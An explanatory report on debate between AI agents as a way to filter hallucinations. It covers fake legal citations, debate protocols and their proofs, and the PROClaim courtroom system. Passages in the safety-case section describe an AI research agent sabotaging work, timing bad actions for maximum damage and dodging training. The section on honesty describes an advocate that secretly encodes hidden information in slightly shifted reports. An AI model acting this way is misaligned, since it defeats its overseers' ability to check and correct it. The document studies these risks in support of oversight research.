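# Prosecutor, defence and judge: using debate between AI agents to filter hallucinations from AI decisions

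## What the three agents do, and what counts as filtering a hallucination

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods as fact. One way to catch these statements before anyone acts on them is to hold a kind of trial. One AI agent, the prosecutor, argues that a claim is false or unsupported and should be removed. Another, the defence, argues that the claim should stay. A judge, which may be a third model or a person, reads the arguments and decides. Builders of fact-checking and grading systems took these roles from the courtroom. In 2018, the AI safety researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar protocol called debate, in which two AI agents argue for opposing answers before a judge. Their starting point was scalable oversight, the search for methods that let a weaker supervisor check the work of a more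 capable AI.

### An invented precedent

In June 2025 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) of England and Wales, which also acts for foreign states in extradition cases, filed written arguments against two people appealing against extradition to Romania. They disagreed partly over *Pilecki*, an older House of Lords decision on how to apply the four-month minimum sentence for extradition. To show that later courts had continued to follow *Pilecki*, the CPS cited several cases, each with a year and a reference number. These included *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, which do not exist. Nine days after the first filing, a junior barrister repeated the material in another document, and nobody spotted the error at the permission stage of the appeal. The High Court judge described what had happened in a postscript to the July 2026 judgment in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva,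 Romania*. The CPS eventually accepted that the citations had probably come from AI, but said the critical failing was that the reviewing lawyer had not properly checked the document before filing it.

The opposing lawyers searched the usual legal databases for the cases, found nothing, and wrote to the CPS in February 2026. It later emerged that the junior barrister on the CPS's own side had also failed to find them and had raised the matter independently shortly before. Both sides discovered the errors by looking up the cases, so the episode is not strong evidence for having a prosecutor agent, whose job is to attack the other side's claims. The errors surfaced before the hearing and had no effect on the result.

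How common this is depends on what one counts. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three British cases in February 2025, and by late October 2026 his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had 100 entries, including suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones. He provisionally classes 64% as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms. False citations also have other causes. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reported in November that a senior Crown prosecutor's record of a decision to continue a prosecution referred three times to a non-existent *R v J*. The prosecutor said she had meant a real House of Lords case with a similar name. The court did not say how the mistake arose, so AI may have had no part in it.

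Outside a courtroom, it may be nobody's job to object. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, examines a decision to keep an Israeli club's supporters away from a match in Birmingham. West Midlands Police had given the city's safety advisory group a paper mentioning an earlier match between the club and West Ham United that Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, had made up. The group had decided on the ban a week before the date of that paper, so the invented match did not cause it. But an earlier police letter, sent six days before the decision, contained questionable claims about disorder in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. The committee concluded that the group had not challenged the police evidence enough.

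### False, or merely unsupported

In this report, a hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates these faults into factuality hallucination, where the text conflicts with what is known about the world, and faithfulness hallucination, where the text goes beyond the material the model was supposed to work from.

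An answer can contradict its source text and still be true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but one who works on general question answering would call it correct.

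Their remedy is to make the user specify three things in advance: a reference world, the body of facts that claims have to match; the part of that world the model could see; and a conflict policy, a rule for which source to follow when two disagree. The reference world and the policy determine whether each claim in an output is true, false or unknown. The output counts as a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false. In one of their examples, a news item reports that a company had revenue of $2.1 billion and missed analysts' expectations. A model's summary gives the revenue correctly but says the company beat expectations. The second claim is false, so the whole summary counts as a hallucination.

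Liu and colleagues do not count an unknown claim as a hallucination. The broader definition used here does, if the model stated the claim as fact and was supposed to be relying on sources. The prosecutor needs contrary evidence to show that a claim is false, but can show that it is unsupported by pointing out that nothing in the sources backs it up. The defence must then produce a supporting passage or lose. The Birmingham affair is an example, though a human wrote the claim. The police paper said there were 5,000 officers on the streets of Amsterdam, and the chief constable later admitted to the Home Affairs Committee that this was a "professional assumption". A prosecutor with no access to Dutch police records could not have refuted the figure, but could have asked where it came from.

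It also matters how finely a text is divided into claims. The CPS's sentence about *Pilecki* contained at least three: that *Vlad v Romania* exists, that the court in it applied *Pilecki*, and that courts have gone on applying *Pilecki*. The first is false, so the second is too. The third is true, as the High Court confirmed in the same judgment. Striking out the whole sentence would also have removed this correct statement of the law. Dividing a text into claims requires care with hedges too, because "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims that need different evidence.

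### Who sees what, and what a verdict does

The prosecutor and the defence are the advocates, or debaters in the safety literature. Both usually receive the claim and either the source documents or a search tool for retrieval, which means fetching documents from a collection to base arguments on. If there is more than one round, each advocate reads and answers what the other wrote.

Designs differ most in what they let the judge see. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judge with a fixed context, which sees only the item and whatever came with it, from a judge that can look for evidence before ruling. Suppose the agents are debating whether *Vlad v Romania* is a real case. The prosecutor says it searched and found nothing, and the defence replies with a plausible year, court and case number. A judge with a fixed context can choose between these claims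 only by how convincing they sound, while a judge with access to a case-law database can settle the question with one query.

There is some evidence that the information available to a judge can alone matter a great deal. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) describes an experiment on AI agents that write software. In one comparison, which involved no advocates, a judging agent that could inspect the agents' intermediate steps disagreed with the majority of human evaluators 0.3% of the time, while a model that saw only the finished work disagreed 31% of the time. A courtroom system that gives its judge better documents and also adds a prosecutor and a defence may therefore improve because of the documents rather than the debate.

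The judge can keep a claim, strike it out, or send it to a person. If it keeps the claim, the text goes forward unchanged. If it strikes out a claim in a decision, the claim no longer counts as a reason for that decision, and somebody may have to make the decision again without it. Claims that are not known to be true or false naturally go to a person, although a designer can instead have the judge strike out anything unproven.

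The names of the roles do not reliably show what each agent does. In the grading system CourtEval, as Yu describes it, a critic acts as prosecutor and attacks the text, a defender argues for it, and the judge gives a score before hearing either of them and then revises it. These roles match the usage in this report. But in a system modelled on a civil lawsuit, a plaintiff puts the claim forward and the "defence" argues that it is false. Readers who compare two systems have to check which side each advocate argues and whether the agents do different jobs. You et al. found that the same label could refer to a line in a prompt, a fixed sequence of steps or a component with its own tools. They do not count it as a genuine checking process when agents with different names each repeat the same overall scoring task.

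### Trials, discussions and grades

The word "debate" has a second meaning in this field. In multiagent debate, a method Yilun Du and colleagues published in 2023, several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They repeat this for a few rounds and usually end up agreeing. No copy is assigned a side, and there is no separate judge. Later systems gave the agents different personas. According to Yu, agents in one such system, ChatEval, discuss the quality of an answer, and their ratings correlated with human judgments roughly 10–16% better than those of a single prompted model. The benefit shrank when all the agents had the same persona.

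Cooperative discussion works best when the participants make different mistakes, because each can then correct the others. If they all share a false belief, none of them has been told to doubt it. They may also agree too early, and You et al. warn that a rule for ending the discussion must guard against suppressing useful evidence that only a minority holds. Assigning sides prevents premature agreement, since the prosecutor has to object whatever it believes. But when a claim has a definite answer, one of the two advocates must argue for the wrong one, so the judge always hears a case for the falsehood, which a capable model may make persuasive.

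The simplest alternative is to ask one model to grade the answer, which is inexpensive and done on a very large scale. Yu lists known weaknesses, including a bias towards long answers and phrasing like the grader's own, and cites an attack in which a meaningless response, presented in the right way, won high rankings from GPT-4, now an old model. Yu also reports that CourtEval, ChatEval and similar systems agree with human raters better than single graders do. Those ratings measure the quality of summaries and conversations, which is related to removing false statements but not the same. A comparison by You and colleagues of five judges that carry out their own checks found uneven gains on three common benchmarks.

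To find out whether the arguing itself helps, experimenters need comparisons that change one thing at a time, and two recur in the research. In direct judging, the judge decides without hearing any arguments. If a judge does better after a debate than in direct judging, something in the debate was useful, though it may only have been the information the advocates brought. Consultancy is a harder test, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. The adviser can know as much as the debaters and argue as well as they do, but it has no opponent. If experimenters give the adviser the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes it will be right half the time, which is no better than chance on a question with two possible answers. When debate beats consultancy, the likely reason is that the opponent exposed something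 the judge would otherwise have missed.

However, consultancy may be too weak a baseline, because people who deploy an AI adviser do not normally tell it to argue for a wrong answer half the time. If debate beats consultancy but not direct judging, it protects the judge from a bad adviser but leaves the judge no more accurate than deciding alone.

### The arithmetic of a filter

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system produces 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. The trial removes 80 of the false claims, along with 90 of the 900 true ones.

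| | Kept | Struck out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| False claims | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All claims | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The judge lets through 20 false claims, called false acceptances, and strikes out 90 true ones, called false rejections. The result is good for readers of the surviving text, where the share of false claims has fallen from 10% to 2.4% (20 of 830). It is poor among the rejected claims, 53% of which (90 of 170) were true.

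A single accuracy figure hides both facts because it counts the two kinds of error equally. The judge ruled correctly on 80 false claims and 810 true ones, an accuracy of 89%. A judge that kept every claim would have scored 90%. Very different filters can also have the same accuracy. A judge that struck out 40 false claims and 50 true ones would also be right 890 times in 1,000, but 6.6% of the surviving claims would be false, nearly three times the share left by the first judge.

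The results also depend on how many false claims there were to begin with. Let p be the share of claims that are false, s the share of false claims that the judge strikes out, and r the share of true claims that the judge strikes out. Then

false share among kept claims = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

true share among struck claims = (1 − p)r / [(1 − p)r + ps]

In the example, p is 0.1, s is 0.8 and r is 0.1. If the same judge checks 1,000 claims from a much better model, only 10 of which are false, it removes 8 false claims and 99 true ones, so about 93% of the claims it discards are true. With a poor model that gets half its claims wrong, only 11% of the discarded claims are true, but 18% of the remaining claims are still false. Many test sets are half false, so an error rate measured on them gives little idea of what share of the discarded claims will be true in use.

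Sending the rejected claims to a person helps with only one of the two kinds of error. If the reviewer ruled correctly on all 170, the 90 true claims would be restored, and the reviewer would have read 170 claims instead of 1,000. The 20 false claims that were accepted would remain, because nobody would review them.

Whether the trial is worth holding depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Compared with keeping everything, the judge in the example prevents 80 false acceptances and creates 90 false rejections. Leaving aside the cost of running the agents, that is a gain if a false acceptance does more than 1.125 times the harm of a false rejection. In a court filing it almost certainly does, because a lawyer can usually manage with one authority fewer but may have to apologise to the court for citing an invented one. In a summary of a patient's notes it may not, because the judge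 might strike out a true sentence about a penicillin allergy.

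## Why an honest advocate should win, and where the reasoning breaks

An advocate can lie, and the judge in a debate may know less than either side. The argument that the truth should still have an advantage comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). The paper describes a game in which two agents see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most useful true information. Unlike a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, the agents choose their own sides, so both may give the same answer.

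The game is zero-sum (one agent's win is the other's loss), so neither gains by letting the other's error pass. The agents take turns, so each can answer what the other has just said. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover beaches, temperatures and the time of year, but the debate follows a single line of argument because each agent picks its strongest reply and loses if it switches to a new argument.

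The judge therefore does not have to assess the whole question, because the debate can end at a statement small enough to check, such as one about how long the passport office takes. But the judge must be able to check that statement. Irving and colleagues note that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

The remaining premise is the conjecture that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar's story has to fit every fact the opponent might raise, so the opponent can refute it with a single fact that doesn't fit. If the conjecture holds, each agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, and training agents to win should make them honest. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the conjecture holds in a particular setting.

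### A ledger with a false total

Suppose a ledger has 1,024 entries that add up to £612,400, and the defence claims that they add up to £613,400 (these figures are invented). The judge has no time to add up all the entries, so the defence must give a subtotal for each half, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to the claimed total. If they do, at least one of them must be wrong, because the claimed total is wrong. Say the defence gives £301,150 for the first 512 entries, which is correct, and £312,250 for the rest, which is £1,000 too much. The prosecutor has also added up the entries and says that the second subtotal is wrong. The defence must now split that half in two and give a subtotal for each part.

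Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after ten rounds only one entry is left. By then the defence has had to claim that entry 700 is £1,450. The judge looks it up and finds £450. The judge has done ten additions and read one entry. If the original total had been right, the defence could have given correct subtotals throughout, and the prosecutor would have ended up disputing a correct entry. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to check a count of the prime numbers below a huge number, and the judge tests a single number at the end.

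The prosecutor has the harder job, because in every round it has to identify which half contains an error. If only one entry were misstated and the prosecutor guessed each time, it would reach that entry in one debate out of 1,024.

### What the complexity result promises

Irving and colleagues make the judge's advantage precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. With one adviser, it can also answer those in NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. For example, a completed Sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution, and it is quick to check even though it may be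 hard to find.

With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most experts believe it is much larger. One example is working out who wins a board game of limited length when both players make the best moves. In symbols, the first debater wins on question q if

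∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

The first debater can force a win if it has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the second debater replies (x₁), the first has a further answer x₂, and so on until the judge H rules in its favour. A single adviser provides only x₀. The class of questions that debate can settle grows with each extra exchange, and it reaches PSPACE when the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question.

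This result leaves out most of what could go wrong in practice. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move. The judge is a program that applies its test without error, whereas human judges may favour what they already believe. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only".

### Four or six pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues ran their only reported experiment on images of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from six of its pixels picked at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two agents that could see the whole image then each named a digit, one correctly and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The judge chose whichever of the two digits looked more likely, and it was right in 88.9% of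 debates. With four pixels instead of six, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

Part of the gain comes from the format, because the judge chose between two digits in the debate, one of them correct, instead of among all ten as it did alone. In a harder version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. Accuracy was then 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, still better than with random pixels. The honest agent's pixels helped the judge more than the liar's misled it. But neither agent could fake a pixel, as an advocate arguing in words can invent evidence.

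### Flaws that neither side can find

In the ledger, the prosecutor can find the wrong half by adding it up. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which few steps make it wrong, and the argument is too long to search.

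They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. An honest debater can show that it has prime factors by running a standard test that doesn't need to find them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which, and RSA encryption depends on that being infeasible for numbers of this kind. The honest debater can say only that there is an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

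Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat a debate, since a judge could learn to distrust it. The physics arguments worried them more, because they could see no feature that separated the dishonest ones from the honest ones. They also describe how to construct a dishonest argument of this kind. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong, and argues that the subclaim supports the answer. It then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either has a true claim to defend or has built up enough plausible false assumptions to support almost anything.

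This undercuts the 2018 result, which needs debaters with unlimited computing power. According to Barnes and Christiano, a judge listening to debaters limited to polynomial time can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge that can toss coins and occasionally err, so most of the gain from having a second debater is lost. The problem arises with claims that rest on many steps, such as the result of a long calculation or an engineering review, but not with an invented court case, which one search exposes.

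### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making the defence write out its entire argument at the start, in steps that a person could check, so that it cannot hide an error in an unexpanded subclaim. The prosecutor names one step as wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. For the ledger, the defence would write down every running total, and the prosecutor would point to one that does not follow from the total before it.

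The name refers to efficiency for both the honest debater and the human judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and it can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

Human raters do not always agree, so one version of the protocol uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine an AI system reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out a study as flawed and estimates that three-quarters of human raters would agree. If the opposing agent objects, raters look at that study, and the system wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters. This works only if small changes in the raters' probabilities have a limited effect on the final answer. The number K describes that limit. If no probability changes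 by more than some amount, the chance of a final "yes" changes by less than K times that amount.

The number of human judgments does not grow, but it can still be very large. Under the published formula, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million samples of human judgment, even with K = 1. The formula is used to prove a theorem. A practical system would use far fewer samples, but the theorem would not cover it. The protocol also needs an argument short enough for the defence to write out in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the human judgments are wrong on some questions.

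### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to breaking a claim down gradually, but no longer require anyone to find the flaw. Their prover does the work of the defence, giving an answer and splitting it into subclaims. The estimator replaces the prosecutor and only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. It begins by putting a probability on the prover's original question. Each round then goes as follows:

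1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Together these imply a probability for the current claim. If it differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference and the estimator loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, the prover pays.
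5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the reward depends on how far the estimator's figure was from that verdict. The stakes rise each round, so an estimator that gains from false figures early on loses more from them later.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. One of them is false, but neither agent can tell which. In the original kind of debate, the prosecutor would have to pick one and would probably pick wrongly. The estimator can instead say that exactly one of the ten is false, which makes each 90% likely to be true and the whole claim false, as the estimator said at the start. Now suppose the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, and a person judges whether the subclaim is true. Leaving aside the scaling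 of the stakes, the prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so it earns nothing on average.

The guarantee depends on the argument's stability. An argument is ρ-stable if an error probability of at most ε in each subclaim's answer leads to an error probability of at most ρε in the conclusion. If a drug worked in two-thirds of its studies, the claim that it worked in most of them has ρ = 4. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 10.

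Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over d rounds, whatever the estimator does, if its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim. They also prove that for any prover, there is an estimator that needs only limited extra computation to keep the prover's average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one.

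An honest prover that has only an unstable argument may lose even though it is right. In a filter, this would be a false rejection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest using a computer proof checker for mathematical proofs, which are the obvious example because one bad step ruins them.

The protection against a dishonest prover also holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes that the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator adapts to it. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so in practice training would have to find one. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The main theorem in an earlier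 preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected theorem.

### How much the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how many bits (yes-or-no symbols) a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. Suppose a computation has s steps, each combining two earlier bits into a new one. The defence writes down the result of every step, and the prosecutor identifies a faulty step, which takes log₂ s bits. The judge then reads that step's result and its two inputs, so log₂ s + 3 bits are enough.

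They show that for essentially all the PSPACE questions of the 2018 result, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, n, and that if the answer depends on every bit of the input, any judge must read at least log₂ n bits. For an input of a million bits they give a figure of around 20, which is close to the minimum. If deciding the question took a trillion elementary steps, the formula would give 43, which is still very few.

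But the debaters again have unlimited computing power. The judge can stop after reading 43 bits only because the prosecutor knows which of the trillion steps to name, and an obfuscated argument keeps the prosecutor from knowing that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read so few bits if the debaters had limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models come close to that number.

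### The price of a delicate argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol for a prosecutor that cannot tell which subclaims are false. The defence splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The prosecutor first checks how easily errors in the subclaims could overturn the conclusion. If they could do so too easily, the defence loses immediately. Otherwise, the prosecutor picks a subclaim at random, using suitable odds, and the process repeats until a person judges the last one.

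Suppose the defence says that 66 of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and both sides have agreed to accept the majority view. If most of the papers do not support it, the defence must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66, so a prosecutor who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a misdescribed one. The rules do not allow an argument like "50 of the 99 papers support the assumption", where one misdescribed paper would be enough to reverse the result and the prosecutor might have to check all 50 to find it.

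The measure of delicacy is called fractional block sensitivity. Each subclaim gets a weight, such that any set of errors able to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights, and it equals the stability number ρ. If the prosecutor picks subclaims in proportion to the weights that give this smallest sum, it has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false. Over d levels, it catches the defence with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d.

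With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ final claims, nearly a million. An honest defence wins every debate if it can find arguments that are not too delicate and can answer every subclaim in them. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and each side does best by following the rules whatever the other does. In these respects it is stronger than the guarantee for prover-estimator debate.

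The protocol treats the human verdict on the last claim as correct by definition. If people were wrong about 1% of these claims, independently each time, an honest defence would have an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 190 debates, so a single loss would no longer prove that the defence was wrong. The user would have to compare loss rates, 1% for an honest defence and perhaps 2.5% for a dishonest one, which would take many more debates.

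Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask for verdicts. A reliable check needs on the order of ρ^d verdicts, counting both the judge's questions and the prosecutor's own predictions of the answers. In the ledger, the defence's case at each level depends on both halves being right, so ρ is 2, and over ten levels ρ^d is 1,024. A prosecutor that cannot tell which half is wrong therefore has to do as much work as reading every entry.

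### True statements chosen for effect

All these results concern whether the judge reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) examines what else the judge may come to believe during the debate. In its example, two agents debate whether a bridge is unsafe, and the advocate who correctly says it is wins. But this advocate chooses its evidence to also suggest that neglected maintenance is the cause, which nobody asked the judge to decide.

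Their theorems concern a narrower case, based on the probabilistic version of doubly-efficient debate. An advocate reports a probability at each step, and the protocol tolerates small errors, so the advocate can shift every report slightly up or down depending on a hidden fact it wants to signal. Holland and colleagues prove that if the shift Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is now 150K rounded up, the advocate's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the target level for undistorted reports. The information in the transcript about the hidden fact, however, grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until it approaches the maximum possible. The result assumes an honest opponent, a hidden fact that is uncertain, and steps whose probabilities all lie between 1% and 99%.

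With K = 1, the allowed shift is about 0.04 percentage points, so Δ²T takes roughly six million steps to reach 1. A debate between language models about one claim in a report is far shorter. Selecting evidence one-sidedly, as in the bridge example, could work much faster, but the theorems do not cover it.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opposing agent challenge the average error over the last W steps as well as the error in a single step. An advocate that persistently shifts its reports by 1/(d√W) or more then wins at most one debate in 150, while one that reports accurately on a true claim still wins at least 60% of debates. The judge has more to check as W grows, and smaller shifts can still pass the check.

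### From a theorem to a system in use

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true before a company could rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

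In a summary of the sketch, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists four claims that the developer would have to defend. The first is that training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play. The second is that, when they play that well, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε of cases. The third is that continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising above ε. The fourth is that an agent with an error rate no higher than ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

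Each claim rests on something nobody can yet fully establish. A model might avoid trying certain winning strategies in training so that training does not reinforce them, and UK AISI says it does not know how to rule this out. The bound on errors needs a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. The sketch uses prover-estimator debate, which requires stability. The bound also needs human judges without large systematic errors, since random mistakes should average out over training but shared biases do not. UK AISI concludes that nobody could make a strong case along these lines with current techniques.

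*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a more general criticism, comparing this and similar work with practice in industries where failures can kill people. Developers in those industries use a safety case to guide how they handle hazards throughout a system's life. According to the paper, AI developers have mostly used safety cases to justify systems they have already built.

Even if all four claims held, the agent would still make some mistakes, and the sketch assumes that each one does as much damage as possible. The sketch therefore applies only where a few bad actions cannot do serious harm. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a run, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad. The chance of sabotage in one run is about 1 in 6,000 if it takes five bad actions, but 39% if it takes only one. An agent deliberately trying to cause harm could also save its errors for when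 they would do the most damage.

Continued training does not help with a single grave decision either, because the correction comes after the harm. UK AISI suggests debating many candidate actions before the agent carries one out, but says it is far from confident that this would work.

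## How one claim goes through a trial

The theorems assume ideal advocates and judges, but a working fact-checking system has to use ordinary language models. PROClaim is probably the most fully documented system with a courtroom design. *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works and includes the record of one trial. The claim, which is false, was "Heart muscle cell damage is not an associated condition among hospitalized COVID-19 patients." It comes from Check-COVID, a collection of claims from pandemic news that researchers checked against scientific papers.

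PROClaim calls the agent that argues for the claim the "Plaintiff" and the agent that argues against it the "Defense". This report calls them the defence and the prosecutor, respectively. In the first trial, the defence was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the prosecutor was DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model. Because the claim is negative, the defence had to argue that heart damage is not associated with COVID-19, and the prosecutor had to argue that it is.

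### Splitting the claim

First, a third model, DeepSeek-R1, lists the premises that must hold for the claim to be true. Here it listed seven, including that clinical studies do not report much heart muscle damage in these patients and that autopsies do not show it.

PROClaim uses the premises to search for evidence, so a bad list can skew the whole trial, and this list had problems. Its first premise, that patients have detectable signs of heart muscle damage in their blood, would count against the claim. Two others compared COVID-19 patients with people who had other viral infections or no COVID-19. The claim mentions no other patients, although "associated" can imply a comparison. The defence later based most of its case on that comparison.

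Splitting a claim into subclaims does not always help. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested splitting on real-world claims with separate evidence for each subclaim. It improved the overall verdicts when the evidence matched each subclaim and the subclaim verdicts were reliable. When the evidence was coarser or the subclaim verdicts were unreliable, splitting could make no difference or make the overall verdicts worse.

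Leaving a claim whole can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker often accepted a claim with several parts because the evidence supported some of them. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) found the opposite error after joining four claims into one and asking a panel of three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whether the evidence supported all four. When the evidence did support all four, the panel said yes only 3.8% of the time.

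### Admitting the evidence

PROClaim searches a database of abstracts from medical papers about COVID-19 from 2020 to 2024. It turns each abstract into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the abstracts whose embeddings are closest to that of the query. The first search uses the claim itself and returns five abstracts. Further searches use the premises, and others look separately for evidence for and against the claim. Without these separate searches, one advocate might have little evidence to use, because a search on the claim's own wording may mostly find papers that agree with it.

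A model then gives each abstract a score from 0 to 1 for relevance and another for credibility, and multiplies them:

weight = relevance × credibility

PROClaim multiplies an abstract's relevance score by its credibility score. It admits the abstract if the result is above 0.5 and marks it as disputed if the result is above 0.1 but no higher than 0.5. An abstract with a relevance of 0.8 and a credibility of 0.7 gets 0.56 and is admitted, while one that scores 0.7 on both gets 0.49 and is disputed. Chowdhury and colleagues multiply the scores to keep out "scientific hearsay", meaning material that is relevant but unreliable. But an abstract with a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.3 would still get 0.27, so PROClaim would mark it as disputed rather than exclude it.

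In the heart case, PROClaim admitted 21 abstracts, with weights from 0.54 to 0.81, and marked two items as disputed. The weights are a model's impressions of a short text, so they are less precise than they look. The scoring step does not check whether a journal has retracted the paper or whether later studies failed to repeat its result.

### Arguing, searching and arguing again

The advocates can look for more evidence in every round. Each one names a gap in the evidence, and a model turns this into a search query. A presiding judge, the Chinese model Qwen3-235B, rewrites the query to make it more precise, and the search returns up to three abstracts. PROClaim keeps only those that differ enough from what it already has:

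novelty = 1 − similarity to the closest document already admitted

If the closest document has a similarity of 0.85, the novelty is 0.15, and PROClaim rejects the abstract because the minimum is 0.2. If the similarity is 0.6, the novelty is 0.4, and PROClaim accepts the abstract.

The defence asked for studies comparing heart injury in seriously ill patients with and without COVID-19. It then argued that a high level of troponin, a protein released into the blood by damaged heart muscle, is a sign of severe illness in general. It cited studies that had found heart injury about as often in patients without COVID-19 as in patients with it at the same hospital. The prosecutor replied that autopsies of COVID-19 patients had found dead heart muscle cells and inflammation of the heart.

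Either side can ask for an expert witness. The defence asked for a cardiologist, and the presiding judge agreed. Hermes-3-405B, a general-purpose model instructed to act as an expert, filled the role. Its testimony that the autopsies were direct evidence of heart damage went against the defence.

After each round the advocates grade their own arguments:

self-critique score = 0.4 × logic + 0.3 × novelty + 0.3 × rebuttal

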